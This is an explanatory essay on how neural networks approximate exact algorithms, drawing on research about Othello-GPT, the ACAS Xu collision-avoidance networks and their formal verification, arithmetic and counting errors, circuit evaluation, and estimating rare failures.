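Other researchers are adding recurrence to transformers. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) feed the result from each token into the processing of the next. On sequences of five-object swaps eight times as long as those in training, their network gave the right final order 97% of the time, compared with less than 1% for an ordinary transformer. When they passed the result on only once every four tokens, accuracy on sequences of 64 swaps fell from 100% to 20%, but accuracy on parity stayed at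 99%. This fits the theory, in which parity has a shallow shortcut and five-object swaps probably don't.

Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, wrote rearrangements as lines of code with occasional printouts of the state. Recurrent networks with linear updates learned to track the state, while transformers failed. But when the code didn't fully reveal each change, the linear networks could do worse than recurrent networks with nonlinear updates.

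### The board inside an Othello model

A board game has a far larger state than a row of five objects. In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a disc flips depends on the colours of its neighbours, which depend on earlier flips.

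*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from only the list of previous moves, and its top choice was illegal in 0.01% of positions. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

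Probes could also read the board from the network's activity. They worked best when they labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Changing the activity to represent a different board made the network predict moves that were legal on that board. Many researchers took this as evidence of a world model, an internal representation of the situation behind the text. In 2026, *How High Is 0.6?* compared the probes with simple guesses made from the move list without simulating any flips, and concluded that the world-model claim holds most strongly for the "mine" and "yours" labels.

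None of this shows how the network works out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found evidence that it combines many local rules. Under one rule, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule wrongly fires when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers correct the result. The network's estimate for a square often moved back and forth from layer to layer, as it would if the network were combining many unreliable rules.

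The report also found neurons that detect the patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in three of the later layers recognised about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. Switching off one of these neurons lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 percentage points on average, so the model did not depend heavily on any one of them.

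Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Short decision trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. When the researchers replaced these neurons with their decision trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but when they removed the neurons, its predictions became much worse. More than half of the layer's neurons did not fit a short rule, so the rules explain only part of what the layer does.

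The world model and the bag of heuristics don't conflict, because one describes what the network represents and the other describes how it computes that representation. But the evidence counts against the stronger idea that the network plays through the game move by move. A commenter on the 2024 report explained that it could hardly do so, because it finishes its representation of the board around layer 5, too late for the early layers at the next move to use it. Merging moves in pairs wouldn't help either, because the vectors in that construction grow with the number of states. The board's 64 squares, with three possible contents each, give about 3 × 10³⁰ combinations, even if many can never occur in a game.

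If the heuristics cause the errors, the errors should cluster on unusual boards that few rules cover. The 2024 report proposed testing this. Errors are already known to be more common after a pass. A player with no legal move has to pass, but the move list doesn't mark the pass, so the network has to infer whose turn it is. In the tests for *How High Is 0.6?*, the network's top choice was illegal in 0.06% of all positions, but in 1.33% of those that followed a pass.

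The network's top choice is rarely illegal, but the network still gives some probability to illegal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that this probability, summed over all illegal moves, grew during the game and reached 7.1% by move 58. A program that draws moves at random from the network's probabilities would therefore break the rules much more often than one that always plays the top choice.

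The network trained on real championship games was less reliable, choosing an illegal move in 5.17% of positions. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and others, which found that this network could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another, even when both openings led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when a small share of its moves were replaced with other legal ones.

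## Aircraft collision avoidance: a network in place of a table

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions, and wrong advice can cause one. Its developers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a very large table. Researchers then trained neural networks to imitate the table. Every entry has a definite right answer, so they could count exactly how often a network disagreed with the table.

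The system uses seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they reach the same altitude, and the previous advisory. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

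The table holds a score for each advisory in each of 120 million states, which comes to 600 million numbers and more than 2 GB. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), older avionics computers would need a version smaller than about 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

### Compressing the table

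In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 weights to reproduce the table's scores. The network takes up 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size.

Ordinary training gave accurate scores but preserved only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories, because the two best scores are often close. The figure rose to 90–94% when training put a larger penalty on errors that made the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better.

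The network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of all states, or about 2.5 million. Agreement is higher overall than for turns because most states don't call for a turn. Together, the two sets of figures imply that a program that always answered "clear of conflict" would agree with the table in roughly two-thirds of states or more.

The single network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. In 2018, Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to equal altitude, so only one had to run at a time. In simulations, the first set of networks had 25% more near collisions than the table it imitated.

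One cause was a sudden jump in the table's scores. After a turn advisory, the table lowers the score for "clear of conflict" by a large penalty if the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other on straight paths. The network is continuous, so it blurred the edges of this region, and its scores elsewhere became less accurate too. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and applied it afterwards with a formula. After one more change to the training, the network's rate of near collisions fell slightly below the table's.

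### Checking a network with a solver

Comparing a network with the table tests only the table's grid points, and simulations test only a finite number of encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that can check every input in a continuous region, and applied it to an early prototype with 45 networks of 300 ReLU neurons each.

The solver checks a property, which consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet there. For example, the network must advise a strong right turn whenever an intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and approaching from the left, within certain limits on speed and angle. The solver searches the region for an input that breaks the condition. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

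Each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive (with an output of zero). Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear, and a standard technique called the simplex method can solve the problem. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, far too many to try. Reluplex avoids most of them by treating each neuron's input and output as separate numbers that may temporarily disagree. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network:

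output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the question is whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The solver starts with every value at 0 and repairs one violation at a time:

1. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two neurons, so the solver raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. That neuron's input is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so the solver raises the input to 0.5.
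4. The input equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0. Every rule now holds, and x = 0.5 is an answer.

If x could be at most 0.4, the first neuron could output at most 0.4 and the second would always output 0. These bounds would prove, without any search, that the output could never reach 0.5. In larger networks, the solver considers a neuron's two states separately only after several repairs to that neuron. On the ACAS Xu networks, doing this for about 10% of the neurons often settled all the others.

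Katz and colleagues tested ten properties:

| Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Intruder close, approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved for the one network tested |
| Intruder nearby, after a weak right | Strong left | Proved for the one network tested |
| Intruder far away (two properties) | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for one network each |
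| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" within a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" not ranked worst | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | No answer |
| Large vertical separation, after a weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | False for the one network tested |

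The counterexample to the last property took about 11 hours to find. It confirmed a disagreement between the network and the table that had already appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network. They judged the 35 other failures acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory.

The proofs cover narrow situations. For example, the two properties about an intruder directly ahead apply only at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and within certain speed ranges. The solver also used rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues acknowledge that its answers are not strictly guaranteed.

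### Checking the network and the aircraft together

Each of these properties concerns a single advisory, but avoiding a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them. Bak and Tran (2022) checked the networks and the motion together in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They made favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately.

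They first rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks could receive only a finite number of inputs. They then started from every possible near collision, defined as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart at the same altitude, and worked backwards one second at a time. If a path led back to a starting point outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, they replayed that encounter without rounding.

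This method usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft was flying at 114 feet per second and had already cleared the path of an intruder coming from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The network advised a right turn, which took the aircraft back into the intruder's path. About a minute after the encounter began, the two aircraft were 254 feet apart. In another case, the network advised a turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way.

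Random simulation rarely found such cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at equal altitude and found an average of 17 near collisions per 1.5 million. The slowest intruder in these near collisions flew at 928 feet per second, but the backward search found a near collision with an intruder flying at 390.

When the aircraft's speeds were limited to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the search also proved that no path led to a near collision. This proof applies only to the version with rounded inputs. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had earlier obtained safety guarantees for a simpler system with fixed speeds.

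### Errors at the boundaries between advisories

If none of the network's scores is off by more than e, its advisory can differ from the table's only where the table's two best scores are within 2e of each other. The single network's typical error was about 0.9, so most differences should occur where those two scores are less than about 2 apart. These states lie along the boundaries between advisories, much as the 10-weight network's errors all lay beside the line where its two inputs were equal.

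Katz and colleagues measured how close some sets of inputs were to a change of advisory. For one set, changes of up to 0.05 on the network's normalised scale could alter the advisory, but changes of up to 0.025 could not. For another set, even changes of up to 0.1 could not alter it.

Boundary states may be a small share of the table, but any encounter that goes from "clear of conflict" to a turn has to cross a boundary. An encounter also involves many advisories. If the network's advisory differed from the table's 2.07% of the time, independently each second, the chance of at least one difference in a minute would be about 71%. The differences probably cluster, and most are harmless, but the average can't be used to identify the dangerous ones.

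Angles create an artificial boundary as well. The angle to an intruder directly behind the aircraft can be either −180° or 180°, the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. In Bak and Tran's slow-intruder encounter, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right just as the angle jumped from one end to the other. They think this jump likely caused the near collision. Replacing each angle with its sine and cosine would remove the jump by putting the angle on a circle, like the circles that networks learn for modular addition.

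These failures don't show how much harm the compression did, because Bak and Tran tested only the networks. The original table might have failed in some of the same encounters.

### When disagreement is not dangerous

The table is itself an approximation. Its developers shrank it by a factor of 180 from a still larger one, and it handles states between grid points by using the nearest entry. Julian and colleagues compared it in simulation with the single network and with several smaller tables, made by merging similar parts of the original:

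| Version | States with a different best advisory | Near collisions per million encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | – | 154.6 | 55% |
| Merged table, strictest | 0.34% | 154.5 | 55% |
| Merged table, looser | 5.98% | 129.6 | 65% |
| Merged table, loosest | 11.61% | 155.4 | 63% |
| Network | 2.07% | 127.2 | 53% |

Agreement with the table was a poor guide to safety in these tests. The loosest merged table changed more than a tenth of the advisories but had almost the same collision rate as the original. The network had the lowest collision rate and gave the fewest alerts. Julian and colleagues suggest it benefited from varying smoothly between grid points. In one simulated encounter, it advised a turn earlier than the table did and avoided a near collision. However, the simulations concentrated on near misses, so the network's advantage may not hold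 for ordinary traffic.

### Storing the exceptions

An engineer who wants exact agreement with the table can list the network's mistakes and store the correct answers separately. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built such a "safety net" for two simplified, open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every grid point and, wherever a network was wrong, stored the correct answer in a small table. In use, the system checks this small table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry.

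| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Right without the safety net | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combination is an exact algorithm for reproducing the table at its grid points. It rounds any other state to the nearest grid point, so the guarantee does not cover states between grid points. It also reproduces any bad advice in the table.

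Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a full ACAS X table would need, but their systems have far fewer states than ACAS X. A plain list of HCAS's best advisories, at one byte per grid point, would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of its safety net. The same kind of list for VCAS would take about 35 MiB, although the team estimates that more compact storage could reduce the VCAS safety net to 20 MiB. They describe the work as a demonstration of the method and expect a full-scale version to be much larger.

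### Verification and regulation since 2025

The 45 prototype networks are still a standard test for solvers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes the ten original properties as 186 checks, each limited to 116 seconds. In 2017, some of these checks took days or never finished.

Other researchers are working on different kinds of guarantee. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens the proofs that solvers produce, with the ACAS Xu networks as one of its tests. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) puts upper and lower bounds on the probability that a network violates a property, which is more informative than a single counterexample when failures are rare. *Closing the Loop* (2026) is an attempt to combine fast checks of a network alone with checks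 that include the motion of the system it controls.

Europe is still developing its rules. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to each area of aviation. In a paper on its approach, EASA calls for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

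EASA's more detailed 2024 guidance requires developers to quantify how well a network will perform on new inputs. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA acknowledges in the guidance that statistical methods usually give bounds too loose to be useful for large networks. They argue that a safety net meets the requirement by checking every grid point. EASA published a proposed update in June 2026, which was still open for consultation when they wrote their paper.

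## How to recognise an approximate algorithm

Researchers could count every error at the grid points of the aircraft table, but most tasks have too many inputs for that. The eight cases suggest what to look for instead.

| Case | What the network approximates | Which inputs fail | Distance under which wrong answers are close | How researchers found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-largest of two numbers | The line where the inputs are equal | Pairs within about 0.05% of each other | Size of the chosen number | Calculation from the ten weights |
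| Modular addition | Sets of evenly spaced numbers | None in intact networks | Position on the learned circles | Testing every pair, removing circles |
| Short sums | Position on a helix, or the rough size of the sum | No clear group known | Number of wrong digits | Error patterns and patching |
| Long addition | The carry | Close carries, misaligned numbers | Numerical size, for carry errors | Error patterns by column |
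| Multiplication | Running totals in the middle columns | Products with many digits | Numerical size and, in one model, odd or even digits | Comparing a failing network with a successful one |
| Closing brackets | A count, by means of an average | Long lists, stray brackets | Number of brackets | Predictions from the circuit |
| Tracking a state | The latest update, or the combined effect of many | Unusual mixes of instructions, long sequences | None for a one-bit memory | Tests unlike the training data |
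| Collision avoidance | A table of scores | States near a change of advisory | The table's scores for the two advisories | Comparison with the table, solvers |

### What the failures have in common

Many of the failures occur near a boundary where the right answer changes, because a small internal error there is enough to change the output. The 10-weight network confuses nearly equal numbers, language models miss borderline carries, and the aircraft networks mostly differ from the table where two advisories score almost the same. Other failures involve combinations that were rare in training, such as bit strings with far more ones than zeros, or Othello positions after a pass. Long inputs can also cause failures, because averages weaken over long lists and a fixed number of layers can merge only a limited number of steps.

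The wrong answers have less in common. A near miss is close to the right answer in whatever quantity the network estimates, which may not be numerical size. GPT-J's wrong sums are often off by exactly 10, and a misaligned addition can be wrong in nearly every digit. The one-bit memory has no near misses. Someone who looked only for small numerical errors would overlook several of these networks.

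### The shape of errors on ordinary inputs

The cheapest test is to collect wrong answers and look for a pattern. The pattern has to be more common than chance, and chance depends on the model's habits. When Bolton and colleagues found that wrong digits in products tend to stay odd or even, they calculated a separate baseline for each column. If the right digit is y, the chance that a wrong digit has the same parity is

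(frequency of other digits with the same parity as y) / (frequency of all digits except y)

The frequencies come from the model's own answers, which is why the baseline was much higher in the units column than elsewhere. Their significance test treats digits as independent, although each digit depends on those before it, so they regard its p-values as a rough guide.

This test requires observed errors. After n correct answers in a row, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. The multiplication network answered all 1,000 problems correctly, so it could still get about one product in 333 wrong.

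### Near misses with other causes

A near miss doesn't prove that the procedure is approximate, because it can also come from random sampling. Suppose a chatbot samples its answers from its output probabilities, and the only serious competitor to the right answer has a logit 5 lower. The chatbot will still pick the competitor 0.7% of the time. The strongest competitor is often close to the right answer, so a network can produce near misses even if its highest logit is always correct. Researchers can rule this out by always taking the answer with the highest logit.

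Tokenisation is another possible cause, which we can test by changing the tokens while keeping the problem the same. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to count the items in lists of 3 to 15, always taking the output with the highest logit. Some lists contained random strings, which used about four times as many tokens per item as common words. All seven models counted the random strings more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Extra tokens therefore don't explain the errors, although random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may have helped.

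A network might also compute the right answer but output the wrong one. On lists of common words that the models miscounted, a probe could still recover the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled counts. For a list of 11 items, after Qwen 2.5-32B had written the first 1, it assigned a probability of 89% to 2 as the next digit and 11% to 1. Ait Hou and colleagues conclude that the error arises late in the network, after a usable count has formed.

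Two models that make the same kind of near miss may need different repairs. Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 2-27B both tended to turn an odd count into a nearby even one. Multiplying the output of one late feed-forward layer by −0.5 corrected about 20% of these errors in Qwen but only 5.5% in Gemma. In Qwen, the change fixed 84 answers but broke 182.

By the definitions used here, a network that counts correctly but writes the wrong number is still an approximate algorithm as a whole. But the cause of the errors affects which inputs fail. Slips unrelated to the input should affect all inputs about equally, while rounding a rough estimate should cause errors mostly near rounding boundaries. Errors in long addition cluster at close carries, so random slips can't explain them. The counting errors fit neither pattern. They depend on whether the list's length is odd, which shows that slips can also be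 systematic. In general, which inputs fail is more informative than how close the wrong answers are.

### Tests built from boundary cases

If errors cluster at a boundary, testers can find them with fewer tests by choosing inputs near it. The 10-weight network fails on one random pair in 13,000, so testers need about 39,000 random pairs for a 95% chance of seeing an error. On pairs that agree to within 0.01%, it is wrong about half the time, so ten pairs give a 99.9% chance. Testers can also target additions with a column summing to 9, and unusually sparse or dense instruction lists for the one-bit memory.

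These tests cover only the boundaries that someone has thought of. A tester who focused on states where two advisories score alike might never try an intruder directly behind the aircraft, where the only boundary is a jump in how the system represents angles. Boundary tests are also a poor measure of how often the network fails in normal use, because they deliberately overrepresent hard cases.

### Failures predicted from a mechanism

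Looking inside a network can reveal limits to its algorithm that nobody would have guessed. The bracket counter is the clearest example so far. Researchers predicted from its circuit that long lists and stray brackets would cause errors, and both did.

He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, found a similar weakness that a large test had missed. They studied graph neural networks, which keep a vector for every point in a graph and update it using the vectors of neighbouring points. One network had to find the shortest distance from a source to each point. A standard method for this, the Bellman-Ford algorithm, starts with a distance of 0 at the source and a very large number everywhere else. It then repeatedly updates each point v:

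d(v) ← the smallest value of d(u) + w(u, v) among the neighbours u of v

Here w(u, v) is the length of the link between u and v. The network had two layers, enough for two such updates.

To find the circuit, He and colleagues corrupted the input and estimated how much the resulting change in each connection affected the output. They then joined the highest-scoring connections into complete paths from input to output. This reduced 18,240 connections to ten, the minimum that theory predicts for two steps of Bellman-Ford. On graphs of up to 200 points, the ten connections alone did slightly better than the full network, which had trained on graphs of six points or fewer. The distances were still a little off, with relative errors that added up to about 0.05 per graph on average, so the network runs the Bellman-Ford procedure with inexact numbers.

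A second network also had to decide whether each point could be reached from the source at all. It answered correctly for every point in the test set. A program would normally solve this with a separate search, but the network reused its distances:

score = 2.65 − 0.293 × internal distance

A positive score means "reachable". Points that the updates never reach keep a very large distance, so the rule works as long as real distances are short. But the score turns negative at an internal distance of about 9, so if the formula holds, the network will classify a reachable point as unreachable when the only path to it is long enough. Hundreds of random graphs showed no sign of this error, but a single graph with one very long link would test for it. The prediction is uncertain because the circuit alone was right for 98.3% of points and the full network for all of them, so other connections also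 contribute.

A compact circuit is not necessarily exact. He and colleagues also extracted circuits from a network trained on seven graph tasks, and the network's test accuracy ranged from 36% to 98% depending on the task.

### Whether a circuit reproduces the errors

The predictions about brackets and distances each concern one kind of input, whereas error reproduction tests a proposed circuit on all the mistakes a network makes by itself. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, applied it to one of the best-known circuits, which explains how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is Sara, the name that appears only once.

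Zhang and colleagues compared the circuit's choice with GPT-2's choice, not with the right answer, and kept two scores:

- **Correct agreement** is the share of GPT-2's right answers on which the circuit makes the same choice.
- **Error agreement** is the share of GPT-2's wrong answers on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

The separation matters because GPT-2 picked the wrong name in only 884 of 100,000 prompts. A circuit that always picked the right name would agree with GPT-2 more than 99% of the time without reproducing any of GPT-2's errors.

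The researchers tested the original circuit, which others had found by hand, and three circuits found by the automated search methods ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. They replaced the activity of the parts outside each circuit with averages.

| Circuit | Correct agreement | Correct agreement at similar margins | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 91.1% | 11.8% |
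| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 81.9% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 93.0% | 11.4% |

Circuits are usually judged by how much of GPT-2's average margin they preserve, and the hand-found circuit preserves 95.6%. But when GPT-2 gives the wrong name, the circuit usually gives the right one.

The middle column tests whether close decisions alone could explain the lower agreement on errors. When a network makes an error, its top two logits are often close, so even a slight distortion from removing parts could change its answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a right answer to match each error, with the gap between the top two logits equal to within 0.1, and found matches for 805 of the 884 errors. Agreement on these right answers was lower than on right answers overall, as expected for close decisions, but still far higher than agreement on errors.

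The gap is not universal. On a set of science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's circuit matched 80.0% of right answers and reproduced 54.9% of errors, but it matched only 46.7% of the right answers with margins similar to those of the errors. Small margins could therefore explain the whole gap there. For subtraction in the same model, only 20 of 56 errors could be paired with a suitable right answer, which is too few to conclude much.

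Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the hand-found circuit was missing. A search program restored attention heads at particular positions in the sentence, and was penalised for lowering correct agreement or adding too many parts. The final version had 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. The gain depended on which heads the program restored. Adding similar numbers at random gave error agreement of 17% to 41%, and a simple bias towards the repeated name, set to lower correct agreement by the same amount, gave 20%.

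Some of these heads carry information about the object in the sentence. The object affects how well other heads work that normally make GPT-2 less likely to choose the repeated name. When the researchers replaced the information from words like "bone" with information from "snack", the extended circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. A study of correct answers alone could easily miss this weakness.

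A circuit that explains a network must reproduce the network's errors, because one that answers correctly where the network is wrong has left out whatever caused the error. But matching errors is not enough to show that the explanation is right. When there are only two names to choose from, any circuit that errs on the same prompt as the network gives the same wrong answer. In a test with multiple-choice questions, adding a fixed bonus or penalty to each answer letter raised a circuit's agreement with the network's errors from 38.5% to 62.8%, without changing the circuit.

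*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) makes the same point about fitting a proposed algorithm to a network, and offers a way to compare two networks without naming their algorithms. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. All 600 were more than 96% accurate, so test scores could not separate them. Sun and Toneva instead tested whether a network's internal vectors were as similar to another network's as to those of networks known to share its procedure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting networks and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

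### Proof over every input

With a proof, there is no need to guess where failures might be. For addition modulo 59, running all 3,481 input pairs is enough for a proof. ARC derived the 10-weight network's errors from its weights, and solvers have checked parts of the aircraft system over continuous regions.

A proof covers only the property someone chose to prove. It may cover a single advisory but not the encounter that results from many, or it may show that a network agrees with a table that itself contains bad advice. It also doesn't identify the procedure the network uses, since a memorised table of all 3,481 sums would pass the same test as a clock algorithm. Checking every input soon becomes impossible as the numbers get longer.

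### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Where proof is impossible, researchers can try to estimate how often a network fails. If the sample is too small to expect even one failure, ordinary sampling will almost always give an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested alternatives on transformers with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a chosen token would get the highest logit on each of eight kinds of random text. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured with about 4 billion samples. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

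One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare output more common than under the original distribution p. A success on input x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. If q makes an input 10,000 times more likely, each success on it counts as 1/10,000, so the estimate is still correct on average.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, works without finding any examples. Wu and Hilton's main version takes the model's final vector for each ordinary input, splits it into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this would give about 4 billion artificial vectors to check. The method assumes the two parts vary independently, which may be false.

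Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

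In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombined vectors gave estimates that were too high. Their own method works in stages. It starts with typical internal vectors, keeps those in which the chosen token is closest to having the highest logit, makes varied copies of them and repeats until the token has the highest logit. If one vector in ten is kept at each of six stages, the estimated probability is one in a million.

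This method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, recombining vectors did better because it tended to overestimate. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might prefer that bias. Rare outputs can also appear when a model is asked the same question many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of harmful replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simply repeating the question would require.

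*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents ARC's method for random networks. The method describes the distribution of activity in each layer by its averages, correlations and some finer statistics, and calculates how the weights change these from one layer to the next, without using any samples. With as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%.

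None of these methods is ready to measure how often a language model gets a sum wrong. The tests by Wu and Hilton and by Parulekar and Liu look for one fixed token, but the right answer to a sum changes with the input. The sample-free method has good guarantees only for random weights, and it doesn't yet handle the structure that training gives them. Any estimate also holds only for the assumed inputs.

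## How training and size move a network towards an exact algorithm

A failure that is too rare to sample is also hard to remove by training, because the inputs that cause it hardly ever appear in the training examples. This is clear in networks built only to add whole numbers, where researchers can change the network's size and training data and then test which carries it still gets wrong.

### Long carries and a second layer

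Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, writing the answer from left to right. They split addition into sub-tasks and worked out how much each one reduces the loss. Adding the two digits in a column reduces the loss by about 50%, while passing a carry through a column that sums to 9 reduces it by only about 5%, because such columns are less common. The network learned column sums first and ordinary carries soon after. It could pass a carry through one column that sums to 9, as in 45 + 55, but stayed unreliable when the carry had to pass through more than one, as in 445 + 555 or 77,778 + 22,222.

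These failures occur because the circuit uses only three columns to compute each middle digit. One attention head adds the digits in that column, another checks whether the next column to the right sums to 9 or produces a carry, and a third checks whether the column after that produces a carry. Quirke and Barez predicted the failures from this analysis and then confirmed them.

An exact method for adding from left to right must account for every column a carry could come from. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) describes a method that labels each column 0 if its digits rule out a carry, 1 if they guarantee one, and U, for uncertain, if they sum to 9.

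The units column never receives a carry, so a sum of 9 there counts as 0. To find out whether a column sends a carry, the method reads the labels from that column rightward until it reaches one that isn't U. In 445 + 555 the labels are U, U and 1, so the hundreds column sends a carry and the answer starts with 1.

The team trained 46 networks on addition, subtraction or both, and 29 of them made fewer than ten errors in a million test questions. A one-layer network in the same collection made 12,621 errors. The accurate networks had at least two layers, and 60% of their training examples came from a generator that favoured hard cases, for instance by changing digits so that more columns summed to 9. The extra layer seems to have been essential. In their trials, adding more hard examples sped up training but didn't lower the loss, and adding attention heads to a single layer didn't lower it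 either.

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found the same divide on three-digit sums, where two-layer networks reached perfect accuracy and one-layer networks did not. In the two-layer networks, the first layer mostly added digits, and the second determined where a carry was needed and added it. But these networks couldn't add longer numbers until the training data included a small set of longer sums.

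Accuracy also depends on the random seed. Quirke and colleagues trained two six-digit subtraction networks that differed only in their seed. One made 2 errors per million and the other 3,889.

The method with three labels is exact, but the evidence doesn't prove that the networks follow it. An automated search found parts matching every required step in all 27 of the accurate networks that could add. The team intervened on only four networks to test how carries travel. In one five-digit network, they kept the parts they had identified and replaced everything else with averages, which preserved 94% of the accuracy. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen parts preserved none. The identified parts therefore account for most of the network's accuracy, but they don't add exactly on their own.

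Several of the full networks made no errors in a million questions. With 95% confidence, this puts each one's error rate below 3.7 per million. There are ten billion five-digit sums, so each of these networks could still get as many as 37,000 of them wrong.

### What one case in 50,000 adds to the loss

A carry has to pass through five or more columns in only about one of 44,000 random ten-digit sums. Suppose a network handles everything except one such case, which makes up 1 in 50,000 training examples. The loss on an example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives the right answer. If p is 1% on the rare case, that case adds

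−ln(0.01) / 50,000 ≈ 0.00009

to the average loss. Now suppose p is 99.9% on all the other examples. Raising it to 99.91% would lower the average loss by 0.0001. A tiny gain in confidence on sums that the network already gets right is therefore worth more than learning the missing case completely.

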